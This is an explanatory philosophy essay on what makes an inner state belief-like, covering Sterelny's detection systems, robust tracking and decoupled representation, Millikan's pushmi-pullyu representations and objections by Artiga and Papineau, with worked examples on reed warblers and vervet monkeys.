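# Decoupled Representation and Robust Tracking as Marks of Belief-Like States

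## The question and the background it needs

A belief-like state is an inner state of an animal, or perhaps a machine, that registers how things are and helps guide whatever action the situation calls for, which is roughly what we ordinarily take beliefs to do. The term comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) traces how such states could have evolved from much simpler ways of controlling behaviour.

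A cockroach runs when a puff of air reaches it, whether the puff comes from a striking toad or from a person swinging a magazine. A woman who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining may pick up an umbrella, call off a picnic, or ring a friend who is about to set out by bicycle. She may also do nothing, and remember in the evening that the garden needs no watering. Both have picked up something about their surroundings, but most people would say that the woman believes something and would hesitate to say so of the cockroach. The philosopher David Papineau (2004) describes the difference in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* by saying that belief-like states have "no behaviour to call their own".

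The question is what must be true of an inner state for it to count as belief-like. Calling a state belief-like leaves open whether it is a belief in the full sense, but it does require some account of what beliefs are supposed to do.

### Beliefs, desires and action

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. This attitude need not involve reflection or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person has only a few of their beliefs in mind at any one time.

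A belief leads to action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. A woman who thinks it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. If she wanted to get wet, the same belief would lead her to go out without one. This was a problem for philosophers who hoped to define each belief by the behaviour it leads to, since any definition that fits everybody has to mention further beliefs and desires, which are what it was meant to explain. The dependence is expected on the ordinary picture, in which beliefs represent how things are, desires set the aims, and the two jointly cause what a person does. The picture also extends to animals. In an example of Papineau's, an animal that sees a fruit tree shelters under it when it wants to cool down and climbs it when it is hungry.

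Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its typical causes and effects, have tried to spell out the role of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four links that they often mention:

- Reflecting on other beliefs from which P plainly follows tends to produce the belief that P.
- Attending to something in good conditions tends to produce the belief that it has the properties it visibly has.
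- Believing that an action would bring about some result, together with wanting that result and having no stronger contrary desire, tends to produce an intention to act.
- Believing that P tends to lead to saying so, where conditions favour sincerity.

If all four links were required, no animal without language would qualify, but few people require all four. Brian Loar, one of the few functionalists to work out the list in detail, emphasized perception and action, the two links that an evolutionary account can most easily explain.

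Beliefs also differ from desires in what counts as failure. Someone who believes it is raining when it is dry has made a mistake, but someone who wants rain on a dry day has not. So a belief-like state must be able to be wrong.

### Representation, content and function

A representation is something that stands for something else. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists posit representations inside humans, animals and artificial systems to explain how they perform tasks. The content of a representation is how it represents the world as being. The content of the woman's belief is that it is raining, and the belief is true if it is raining and false if not.

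It is not obvious how a clump of neurons can have content. A written sentence has content because readers understand it, but if a thought needed a second thought to interpret it, the second would need a third, and so on without end. Teleosemantics, one family of answers, avoids this regress by appealing to biology. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) illustrates the approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. On this view, the meaning of a call is fixed by the circumstance in which the listeners' response would be appropriate. More generally, if a representation R prompts a behaviour B, and the purpose of the system that responds to R is to achieve an end E, then R represents C, the condition under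 which B achieves E. The account also applies within a single monkey, whose visual system can produce a representation that its motor system acts on.

The scheme leaves room for error, which simpler theories do not. If a state represented whatever caused it, no belief could be false. Suppose Joan glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox caused her belief, the belief would have to mean something like "a cat or a small fox", which would make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains how an appeal to function avoids this problem. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even though it secretes none. Likewise, a state can have the function of occurring when a cat is there, yet occur when a fox is there instead. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever selection favoured it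 for. Several of the theory's defenders hold that learning can also confer functions, which matters for any system that got its dispositions from training and has no ancestors.

How often a state is right does not settle what it represents. Papineau supposes, without claiming that the zoology is accurate, that vervets give the eagle call at the slightest pretext, so that most calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Looking up needlessly does much less harm than missing an eagle, which may be fatal. The call still means "eagle", because looking up benefits the vervets only when there is one.

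Even very simple systems can have representational content. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this steers the bacteria down into deeper water, away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske counted this as representation because the magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-poor water lies. He did not count it as belief, which he thought required an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the question of exactly how rich the set must be as merely terminological.

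Dretske may well be right about the word. But whether the state that now drives one response is available to drive others depends on how the creature is built, not on the word we choose, and experimenters can test for it.

### What talk of belief describes

Sterelny wanted to connect two bodies of fact. He called the first the wiring-and-connection facts, a label he took from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World* (Stich 2004) quotes the definition: the wiring facts concern our internal organization, and the connection facts concern how that organization registers or tracks what lies outside. The second body, the interpretation facts, consists of what people say about one another's beliefs and wants, as refined by psychology, anthropology and economics.

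The Simple Coordination Thesis is the most optimistic view of how our practice of interpreting people relates to the mind's wiring. It holds that our everyday concepts of belief and desire amount to a theory of how that wiring is organized, that our skill at interpreting people depends on this theory, and that we often predict and explain behaviour successfully because the theory is largely true. Suppose a man guesses that his neighbour will take an umbrella, since she has seen the rain and hates getting wet. On this view, such guesses tend to be right because something in the neighbour's head corresponds to the belief and something else corresponds to the dislike. Philosophers usually credit the position to Jerry Fodor.

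There are two well-known ways of rejecting the view that belief talk accurately describes our internal wiring. Eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that belief talk is meant to describe the wiring, but think it does so very badly. They regard beliefs as posits of a theory that science will discard, like phlogiston and the celestial spheres. Daniel Dennett denied that belief talk is meant to describe wiring at all. If a woman boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food, we might say she believes a hurricane may be coming. On his view, this picks out a pattern in her activity that nobody would find by studying her as a physical object, and having the belief is nothing more than fitting that pattern. Dennett accepted that a good enough chess-playing machine would then have beliefs too, provided that crediting it with them predicted its moves accurately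 and simply.

Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, reads Sterelny as arguing, against both camps, that the Simple Coordination Thesis is approximately right for belief. On this view, human heads contain states with roughly the features that our talk about beliefs leads us to expect, and these states are elaborations of simpler control systems. Sterelny based this view on an account of how the states could have evolved. He thought philosophers had overrated the argument from our success in predicting each other, because much of that success might come from other adaptations for interpreting people.

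Stich found Sterelny's strategy puzzling. No critic of everyday psychology had denied that people have inner states that track the world and can guide more than one behaviour, and nobody before Sterelny had clearly distinguished these from states that serve only one. It is therefore hard to see which critics the evolutionary story answers. Stich charitably suggests that Sterelny had noticed a new problem, how such states could have evolved at all, and solved it in the same book. That seems the best reading, and it makes the distinction more interesting than the original dispute. If inner states can be limited to one behaviour, we need evidence to show that a given animal has any that are not.

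Stich also complained that Sterelny never says what ordinary people get wrong about the mind. The book has more of an answer than Stich allows, though it concerns desire. Sterelny holds that everyday psychology is committed, at a minimum, to belief and preference each corresponding at least roughly to something in our cognitive architecture. But Spurrett quotes him as doubting that there is "even a rough mapping" between the preferences we attribute to people and the states that control what they do. If that doubt is right, everyday psychology is wrong about preference. Spurrett thinks Sterelny's argument for the doubt fails.

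One could also deny that belief talk has any fixed commitments. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, compares it to a scientific model, which two scientists can apply to the same thing while disagreeing about how closely the model resembles it. One may use the model only to turn inputs into predictions, while the other treats it as a map of inner causes. People shift between such readings all the time. A driver who wonders whether the car ahead wants to turn left needs only a prediction, but a court that asks whether the accused feared for his life when he fired wants to know what went on inside him. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the Simple Coordination Thesis is wrong about what our concepts commit us to. Anyone may speak of what a dog or a chess program believes, but we would still have to find out, case by case, whether such talk correctly describes its inner causes.

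Sterelny's explanation of why such states evolved starts from what Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Naturalism and teleology*, a chapter first printed in 1996, calls the environmental complexity thesis. This is the claim that cognition exists to help an agent cope with complexity in its surroundings. Where conditions vary, an organism that can adjust its behaviour to them may do better than one that cannot. Some support comes from bacteria. Microbiologists take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, builds on that, but warns that numbers alone are not always a reliable guide to complex behaviour. Signal detection theory has a rival emphasis, on which cognition exploits regularities in the environment by building in biases. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths compare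 the two ideas in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*. The environmental complexity thesis does not predict that animals will get cleverer over time. Almost every species has done well without much intelligence, as Browne points out in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a notice of Sterelny's book. Nor does the thesis depend on any particular theory of how the cognitive machinery works, as a reviewer in Times Higher Education noted. Sterelny had to supply that part himself, by asking which kinds of complexity would favour which kinds of inner state.

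### "Decoupled" and "detached"

Sterelny's decoupled representations are inner states that track some aspect of the world but do not have the function of controlling one particular behaviour. The term is easily confused with "detached". Browne, explaining the idea, writes that registering an object becomes "detached or decoupled" from a specific response, as if the two words were interchangeable. Other discussions of animal minds call a representation "detached" if it can be active when what it stands for is neither present nor recently signalled. The opposite is a cued representation, which is triggered by something in the present or recent situation.

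In this report, a "decoupled" representation is one that isn't tied to any single response, and a "detached" representation is one that doesn't depend on the present situation. A state could have either feature without the other. An animal might climb a fruit tree or shelter under it, depending on its needs, but have the tree in mind only while looking at it. Its representation would be decoupled, but cued rather than detached. An insect might keep a record of where a food store lies for days after its last visit, but be able to use it only to walk there. That representation would be detached but not decoupled. A woman who sees rain through a window has a representation with both features, since she can put it to many uses and can still think about the rain tomorrow under a clear sky.

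### Terms for machines

The same questions arise for artificial systems, and discussing them requires a few terms from machine learning. A neural network is a large set of simple connected units. The units pass numbers called activations to one another, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training changes the weights so that the network does better by some measure. In reinforcement learning, that measure is reward, a numerical score that depends on the agent's actions and their results. The agent's policy is the rule that selects its actions based on its situation. The field also has its own use of "state". *Uncovering the ‘state’* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019) uses the word for an internal representation that summarizes whatever matters for future behaviour on a particular task, whether the agent is an animal, a human or a machine. A language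 model is a network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a piece of information in a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations or the weights and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly, a method called causal intervention.

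## Detection systems and robust tracking

A detection system, in Sterelny's terms, is a control system that links one specific cue to one specific response. Cockroaches use one to escape striking toads. Fine hairs sensitive to the speed and acceleration of air register a gust, and the cockroach turns away from it and runs. The system registers the moving air, not the toad itself. It works because, where cockroaches live, air that moves this way comes from the head of a striking toad often enough to make running worthwhile.

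Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, says the link between cue and response must be exclusive. No other cue may trigger the response, and the animal may not use the cue for anything else. Another of Sterelny's examples is how ants and bees remove dead nestmates from the nest in response to oleic acid, which decaying bodies give off. Pollon thinks the example goes back to a 1958 experiment in which ants dragged away living nestmates that had oleic acid on them, even though the nestmates' resistance showed they were alive.

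A detection system need not be a reflex like the knee jerk, since it can control behavior that takes a while and involves several steps, such as carrying a corpse to the refuse pile. It need not be innate either. Sterelny allows that simple associative learning can set one up. An animal may have many detection systems alongside more sophisticated ways of controlling its behavior. The frog may be largely a bundle of such systems. According to Papineau, one kind of visual information guides its snapping at prey, another steers it round obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the frog's visual system can affect one of these abilities without affecting the others.

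### Where a single cue is enough

Detection systems are simple, so they take few resources to build and run. The animal needs only one kind of sensor and no way of weighing one piece of evidence against another. But anything else that produces the cue also triggers the response. A cockroach that runs from a magazine loses very little, but the mistake does more harm in some of Sterelny's other cases. Fireflies find mates by flying towards the flash sequence of their own species, and certain predatory fireflies produce the same sequence and eat the ones that come. Ants recognise intruders by the absence of the colony's chemical signals. Some parasitic beetles produce those signals and copy the gestures ants use to beg for food, so the ants let them live in the nest and feed them.

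Sterelny classifies environments by how well such cues serve the animal. In a transparent environment, the cues an animal can detect correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. In a translucent environment, the correspondences are complex. The same kind of food may look different from one season to the next, and a poisonous berry may look much like an edible one. An environment is hostile when other organisms cause the difficulty, as camouflaged prey and the predatory fireflies do. These labels apply to an animal's situation with respect to a particular problem, so a firefly's environment may be transparent for the problem of telling day from night.

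Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, argued that some lineages went beyond simple detection mainly because of competition and predation. He was answering writers such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Andy Clark, who had argued that intelligent behaviour typically needs no internal model of the world. He replied that their examples were skewed towards dealings with inanimate things. Unlike rocks, predators and parasites often benefit from looking like something else.

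As Spurrett points out, Sterelny claims only that selection will favour more discriminating control where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and the lineage has some means of achieving it. He is not predicting that animals in hostile environments will evolve such control. Fireflies still fly towards the flashes, and relying on a single cue may remain the best they can do if few of them die that way, or if checking each flash would lose them too many mates.

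### Whether pure examples exist

The cockroach may not be a good example of a detection system. Pollon reviews the evidence on its escape and finds that the gust triggers only the first turn. During the run that follows, the cockroach also uses its eyes, its antennae and further information about the air. Undertaker ants need sight, touch and smell to get a body to the refuse pile, and they drop it where the concentration of faecal matter is high. A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient comes closer to the definition, because the same chemical both starts the movement and steers it. Sterelny even includes birds that return to food they have hidden, because their memory of the place drives only one kind of behaviour. But long-term memory for places evolved much later than the ability to respond to a chemical.

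Pollon concludes that the category is too mixed to be the starting point for the evolution of more complex control, since it already contains some of the complexity that this evolutionary account is meant to explain. He also doubts that the simplest organisms respond to one feature at a time. He argues that creatures such as *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, and the water flea *Daphnia* move towards whatever place is best overall, given several features of their surroundings that would often lead them in different directions.

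Spurrett grants that there may be no confirmed pure example of a detection system, but thinks the notion is a useful idealisation, like the frictionless plane in physics. This seems right, since one can ask how far an animal departs from the ideal, in what direction, and with what disadvantages. But it doesn't fully answer Pollon, who disputes a history in which detection systems came first and other kinds of control grew out of them. If a single-celled alga already balances several signals, that history is hard to defend. However, the distinction between a state that serves one response and a state that serves many does not depend on this history, and neither does the question of how many cues an animal relies on.

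The cue that triggers a response can also differ from the information that guides it once it has begun. The cockroach uses several senses to steer, but the right kind of gust is enough to trigger the first turn.

### States that describe and direct at once

Many writers on animal minds have adopted the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of what the inner state in a detection system represents, if it represents anything. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list to distinguish directive representations, such as desires, from descriptive ones, such as beliefs. The list is directive when it is used for shopping, so if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake. It is descriptive when it is an inventory of what somebody has bought, and then a mismatch means the list is wrong. Millikan proposes that some representations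 are both directive and descriptive at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Millikan's first example is the call a hen gives when she finds food, which brings the chicks to come and eat. If selection has favoured the call only for this effect, the call is directive, with a content something like "come here now and eat". But coming benefits the chicks only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content "here's food now". The honeybee's dance similarly indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan mentions evidence that the dance first makes a bee mark the place on an inner map. She argues that the mark would still be a pushmi-pullyu representation if the bee used it only to fly to the nectar.

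Millikan denies that such a double-sided state is just a small belief joined to a small desire. Beliefs and desires lead to action only in combination, so a creature that has them as separate states must also be able to combine them, a step philosophers call practical inference. An animal therefore has no use for either kind of state until it can make practical inferences. But the chicks don't need to form a belief about food, consult a desire to eat and draw a conclusion. The hen's call sends them straight to the food she has found. So Millikan takes the double-sided state to be more primitive, and holds that separate beliefs and desires developed from it later.

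An animal's state is therefore a combination if the animal can use the descriptive half without the other half, as a premise in working out something else. The bee is a borderline case by this standard. Millikan reports in a note that a bee ignores a dance indicating nectar at a spot where it has itself encountered a large body of water, so what the bee knows about a place can stop it from following the dance. *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* (Danón, 2016) distinguishes "pure" pushmi-pullyu states, which trigger a response automatically and inflexibly, from more complex kinds that Millikan also recognises and that leave the animal more room to adapt. The bee's response to the dance probably belongs with the complex kinds.

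### Artiga's objection

Millikan intended only some representations to count as pushmi-pullyu representations. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's own theory of content implies that all of them do.

That theory is a form of teleosemantics, so what a signal describes depends, as with the vervets' alarm calls, on when the response to it is beneficial. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers hide. Hiding benefits them when there is danger, so the splash means danger. To account for directive content, Millikan adds that a representation directs whatever effect it has the function of producing in its user. But the theory already requires every representation to have a user that does something with it. Every representation therefore both describes the condition its user relies on and directs what its user does,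 so no state can be purely descriptive or purely directive. This is awkward for Millikan, because beliefs and desires were supposed to be such states, and her proposal was attractive mainly because it seemed to explain where they came from.

Artiga rejects an obvious reply based on Sterelny's distinction, which is that a state has directive content only if it has the function of producing some particular response, so a decoupled state would be purely descriptive. He asks us to imagine that beavers respond to a splash in many ways: some hide, some run, some swim over to attack, some guard the burrow, and some stop to reflect on what to do. The splash still means danger, because danger is what makes all of these behaviours worth doing. But to find out what makes them all worth doing, we first need to know which behaviours belong on the list. The splash therefore has the function of producing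 a definite set of effects, and on Millikan's definition it directs them. Artiga adds that even if the reply succeeded, it would not explain purely directive states, because it only explains how states might lose their directive side.

Artiga's argument is a good one against the definition, but it is less clear that it removes the difference the definition was meant to capture. An instruction to hide, run, attack, stand guard or think it over hardly restricts what a beaver does, so something other than the splash must determine which of these a given beaver does. Artiga allows that the directive content of a decoupled state may be much less determinate than that of a coupled one. If so, we can describe the difference without mentioning directive content, by asking whether the state itself or the rest of the animal determines the response.

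A bolder reply defends pushmi-pullyu states independently of Millikan's theory of content. On this view, the reason for believing in them was always that a great many organisms adjust what they do to their surroundings without making inferences, and we need some way to describe the states that let them do it. If her theory implies that every representation is of this kind, the theory is at fault and should be repaired. But if the absence of inference defines the category, there is little reason to extend it to perception or human intentions, as Millikan does. One may also wonder whether a state that takes no part in inference is a representation in more than a marginal sense.

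It makes little difference whether we say that the cockroach's state means "toad, run", that it means only "toad", or that it merely passes a signal along, because the state has only one function.

### Robust tracking

An animal can improve on a detection system by relying on more cues or by doing more things with what it registers. The first improvement is robust tracking, in which the animal tracks a feature through several different cues and doesn't depend on any one of them.

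Sterelny's example is the reed warbler, a small bird. Cuckoos lay their eggs in its nest, and a warbler that fails to spot the cuckoo's egg may end up raising the wrong chick, while one that is too suspicious will throw out its own eggs. According to Spurrett, the warbler decides whether to reject an egg based on the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest.

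A calculation with invented numbers shows what the bird stands to gain. Suppose a warbler has just seen a cuckoo by the nest, so there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain egg is a cuckoo's. The warbler can check the egg's size, colour and timing. Each of these looks wrong for 80 per cent of cuckoo eggs and 20 per cent of the warbler's own. Suppose too that the errors are independent, so an egg with a misleading colour is no more likely than any other to have a misleading size.

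By Bayes' rule, a cue that looks wrong multiplies the odds that the egg is a cuckoo's by four, because such a cue is four times as likely with a cuckoo's egg as with the warbler's own (0.8 divided by 0.2). A cue that looks right divides the odds by four. Starting from even odds, one wrong-looking cue gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance that the egg is a cuckoo's. Three give 64 to 1, or more than 98 per cent. If two look wrong and one looks right, the odds are 4 to 1 again. A bird for which both kinds of mistake are equally bad should therefore go with the majority. It will then be right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, compared with 0.8 if it used only one cue, so using all three cuts its mistakes roughly in half.

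Unlike the other cues, a cuckoo sighting carries no information about which egg is the odd one, but it changes the starting odds that any given egg is foreign. If the warbler has seen no cuckoo, and only one egg in twenty is a cuckoo's, those odds are 1 to 19. If two of the three cues then look wrong, the chance that the egg is foreign is still just 17 per cent, and if all three do, it rises only to 77 per cent. The right verdict on the same egg therefore depends on what the bird saw earlier.

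Now suppose that cuckoos evolve eggs whose colour looks wrong to the warbler no more often than the colour of its own eggs does. The table gives the results for three warblers: one that judges eggs by colour alone, one that goes with the majority of the three cues, and one that rejects an egg only if all three cues look wrong.

| How the bird decides | Own eggs kept | Cuckoo eggs rejected | Cuckoo eggs rejected once colour is faked |
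|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Majority of three cues | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| All three must look wrong | 99% | 51% | 13% |

The bird that relies on colour now throws out cuckoo eggs no more often than its own. The bird that follows the majority is less accurate than before, but it still catches most of the cuckoo eggs, even though it hasn't discovered that colour is no longer useful. If eggs of both kinds are equally common, it is right 80 per cent of the time, as often as a bird using one cue that still works. Colour affects its decision only when size and timing disagree, and in those cases the bird is right half the time.

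The last row shows that using several cues does not by itself make tracking robust. A cuckoo can fool a bird that requires all three cues by faking only one of them. Having several cues protects the animal when the remaining cues can make up for one that fails.

Using several cues also makes it easier to say what a state is about. One can explain the cockroach's run by mentioning only the gust, so a sceptic may say that its inner state is just a link between stimulus and response, whatever information it carries. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a popular criterion, which counts a state as a representation only if it has some independence from specific stimulus conditions. The warbler's state has some independence. Size and timing may lead the bird to reject one egg, and colour and timing another, but the successful rejections are all of cuckoo eggs. According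 to Metapsychology's review of Sterelny's earlier book, *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, he held that representation proper begins with tracking through several channels. Millikan requires less, and counts the hen's call as a representation.

The number of cues also matters for a more general scepticism. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue from game theory that natural selection produces signals that carry far more information about what is useful to an organism than about how things objectively are. Manolo Martínez replies that the argument works only for agents that are cue-driven in Sterelny's sense.

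### One cue or several

One could count the egg's size, colour and shape as three cues for the warbler, or as a single cue, the look of the egg, since the warbler sees all of them. One could also split the cockroach's gust into two cues, speed and acceleration. If the number of cues is arbitrary, so is the line between detection systems and robust tracking.

The calculation above assumed that the cues go wrong independently, which suggests a less arbitrary way to count them. Two cues are separate to the extent that one can mislead while the other does not. If dim light made size and colour misleading together, the bird would gain less from checking both, and if all three cues always failed together, checking three would be no better than checking one. A swung magazine produces air of the right speed and the right acceleration in a single movement, which is a reason to treat the gust as one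 cue. A cuckoo's egg can match the warbler's in colour and still be too big, which is a reason to count colour and size separately. By this standard the senses involved don't matter much, and two cues from one sense may be more independent than two from different senses.

Counted this way, robust tracking comes in degrees and depends on the animal's surroundings as well as on the animal. If cuckoo eggs came to match the warbler's in both colour and size, those cues would fail together, and the warbler in the example that follows the majority would catch only about 30 per cent of cuckoo eggs, even though nothing in the warbler had changed.

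The animal must also use its cues to determine the same thing. The ants have two cues, a chemical signal and a begging gesture, and the beetles in their nest copy both. But if the chemical alone prevents an attack and the gesture alone obtains food, the ants have two separate detection systems, and a beetle can fool them one at a time. An experimenter can test which arrangement an animal has by altering one cue, leaving the others unchanged, and seeing whether the response persists.

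### Many cues, one response

Nothing so far shows that the warbler has a belief. It may gather evidence from half a dozen sources and still use the result only to decide whether to keep the egg. Its inner state could be a pushmi-pullyu representation based on unusually good information, with a content like "cuckoo's egg, get rid of it". Perhaps warblers that have found a cuckoo's egg also guard the nest more closely afterwards, or choose a different site the next year. If the same state caused all these behaviours, the case for belief would be stronger, but the list of cues is no evidence either way on whether it does.

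The reverse combination is also possible. An animal might recognise a predator by a single smell, and then flee, freeze or keep feeding warily, depending on how hungry it is and how far it is from its burrow. Any mimic with the right smell would fool it. Yet it would have response breadth, Sterelny's term for the capacity to respond in more than one way to the same registered feature, which the warbler may lack.

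## Decoupled representations, which serve many responses

A vervet monkey that registers a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight, or just become more alert, depending on circumstances such as how far away the eagle is. This is Sterelny's first example of response breadth, and a simple case of what he calls a decoupled representation. The monkey has an inner state that tracks eagles, but the state does "not have the function of controlling particular behaviors", according to the definition Spurrett quotes.

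Two formulas bring out the difference from a detection system. In a detection system,

response = f(t),

where t is the tracking state, so that the same state always produces the same response. With a decoupled representation,

response = f(t, b),

where b is whatever else the animal registers, including its own condition.

Suppose that out of every ten eagles a monkey registers, two are close, five are at a middle distance and three are far away. The monkey prepares to fight the close ones, hides from those at a middle distance, and watches the distant ones. An observer who recorded only whether there was an eagle would see the monkey hide half the time and might think it erratic. An observer who also recorded the distance could predict its response every time. A monkey that chose among the three responses at random would also respond to eagles in three ways, but its choices would not fit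 the circumstances.

Sterelny's definition concerns a state's function, so not every variation in behaviour counts. A cockroach's runs vary, but the state that the gust produces has only one function, to start an escape.

### Whether robust tracking is part of the definition

Spurrett takes Sterelny to mean that a decoupled representation combines robust tracking with response breadth. But *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post about the book, quotes Sterelny as writing that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response", which leaves out the number of cues.

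To compare the two readings, we can split the animal's task into two steps. The animal first forms a tracking state from its cues, t = g(c₁, …, cₙ), and then acts on it, response = f(t, b). Robust tracking depends on how g works, and response breadth depends on how f works. Each can be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | One response | Several responses |
|---|---|---|
| **One cue** | A cockroach registers a gust and turns to run | A rat hears a bell, then presses a lever if hungry or pulls a chain if thirsty |
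| **Several cues** | A reed warbler judges an egg by size, colour and timing, and throws it out | A vervet sees an eagle or hears another monkey's alarm call, then hides, prepares to fight or watches |

The rat is Papineau's imaginary example, and it is the only case in the table for which the two readings give different results. If decoupling requires robust tracking, the rat's state is not decoupled, since any similar sound would fool the rat. If decoupling requires only broad response, the state is decoupled, provided that two responses are enough.

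The definition supports counting the rat as having a decoupled representation, because what it hears doesn't control any particular behaviour, even though a false bell could easily mislead it. According to the blog post, Sterelny grants that tracking by a single cue could in principle produce decoupled representations, though he thinks evolution is unlikely to combine the two because a single cue is unreliable. So robust tracking probably accompanies decoupling in most animals without being part of what "decoupled" means. Some philosophers use "decoupled" to mean independent of specific stimuli, and *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* lists Sterelny among them. The warbler's state is decoupled in that sense, but not in the sense used here.

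The blog post also questions whether decoupling and response breadth are the same thing. An animal might have many possible actions but no decoupled state, because it uses a separate stimulus to select each action. Another animal might use a decoupled representation stored in long-term memory to decide between only two options.

If response breadth means responding in more than one way to the same registered feature, the first of these animals is not a counterexample, because each of its actions depends on a different feature. But it shows that we can't measure a state's breadth by counting everything the animal can do. The animal with two options is a harder case. Suppose a baboon remembers a leopard at a waterhole and uses the memory only to decide whether to drink there. The memory serves only one behaviour unless staying away counts as a response. But if it does, a frog that snaps at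 flies when hungry and ignores them when full also has two responses to flies, and its state would count as decoupled too. That seems too generous, because hunger may only switch the frog's snapping on and off, without making what it sees available for anything else.

### The redescription objection

In a footnote, Sterelny credits the philosophers Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith with an objection to the vervet example, which Papineau takes up.

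1. The evidence that the monkey's eagle state is decoupled is that the monkey responds to eagles in different ways.
2. Whenever its response differs, it has also registered something different, such as the eagle's distance.
3. The monkey may therefore have several finer states, such as "eagle about to strike", "eagle in the middle distance" and "eagle far away".
4. Each of these finer states leads to only one response.
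5. A state that leads to only one response is not decoupled.

If this is right, the monkey's varied behaviour doesn't show that it has any decoupled state. It may just have three coupled ones.

In the notation above, the objection replaces the two inputs t and b with a single input s, the pair (t, b). We can do this with any function of two inputs, so if being able to describe a state this way showed that it was coupled, nobody would have decoupled states. We could say that the woman at her window has one state for rain when she is about to go out, another for rain when she has planned a picnic, and so on for everything she might do about the weather. The objection is therefore interesting only as a claim about how the monkey is actually built. Perhaps it has three separate mechanisms, and "eagle" is merely our word for what triggers all three.

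Sterelny replies that at least the monkey's representation of a martial eagle as such is decoupled from any specific response. Papineau calls this "fair enough". The reply works if the monkey first registers that there is an eagle and then combines this with the eagle's distance, because the general representation then exists alongside the more specific ones and contributes to all of them. But the reply assumes that the monkey has this general representation, which is the point in dispute.

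We have some reason to expect a general state where an animal has to recognise the same thing in many forms. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* describes how an animal that relies purely on reflexes often needs to connect many perceptual states to the same response. An animal that represents what these states have in common can manage with far fewer connections. Suppose a vervet can recognise an eagle from below, from the side, perched, by its shadow, or through another monkey's call, and that four kinds of circumstance call for different responses. If every combination has its own connection, the monkey needs 5 × 4 = 20 connections. If it has a general eagle state, it needs five connections leading into the state and four rules for what to do next, for a total of nine.

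This saving doesn't prove that vervets have a general state, since evolution often leaves animals with clumsy arrangements. But it suggests an experiment. If a monkey with a general state learns a sixth way to recognise an eagle, it should need only one new connection to respond appropriately in all four circumstances. A monkey with only the finer states would need to learn four, one at a time. Brain damage could also provide evidence. If all the responses depend on a general state, damaging it should impair them all together.

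### Different responses for different ends

Papineau proposes another criterion, on which a representation is decoupled if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivational states. He defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce some definite effect, such as food, warmth or music. The function of a belief-like state is to provide information about the circumstances, and so about which response will achieve the end of whichever motive is active, rather than to produce a definite effect of its own. His example is a fruit tree, which an animal can use for shade or for food.

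If we add m for the animal's motive, the formula becomes response = f(t, b, m). Sterelny's vervet example varies the circumstances, b, whereas Papineau keeps t and b the same and varies m. The advantage is that adding detail to the belief-like state no longer removes the variety of responses. "Eagle" leads to several responses, and "eagle far away" may lead to only one, but "fruit tree, ten metres away, no rivals in it" still leads the hot animal to the shade and the hungry one up the trunk. Papineau therefore says that this kind of decoupling is absolute and doesn't disappear when we combine the state with further belief-like states.

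The two tests can give different results, even for Sterelny's own example. Hiding, fighting and keeping watch are all ways for a vervet to avoid being eaten. They show response breadth, but they don't show that the monkey can use what it has registered for any other purpose. By Papineau's standard, it would be better evidence if a vervet took advantage of an eagle's arrival to feed where its frightened rivals had been. Papineau also points out that an animal could learn by simple association to do one thing on seeing a distant fruit tree and another on seeing a nearby one. It would then have response breadth even if its motives made no difference to what it did.

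A creature with only one aim could never pass Papineau's test, even if it used the same map to plan a hundred different routes. The map would serve only one end, but it would not be tied to any particular behaviour. So it seems better to say that passing the test is enough for a state to be decoupled, but is not required.

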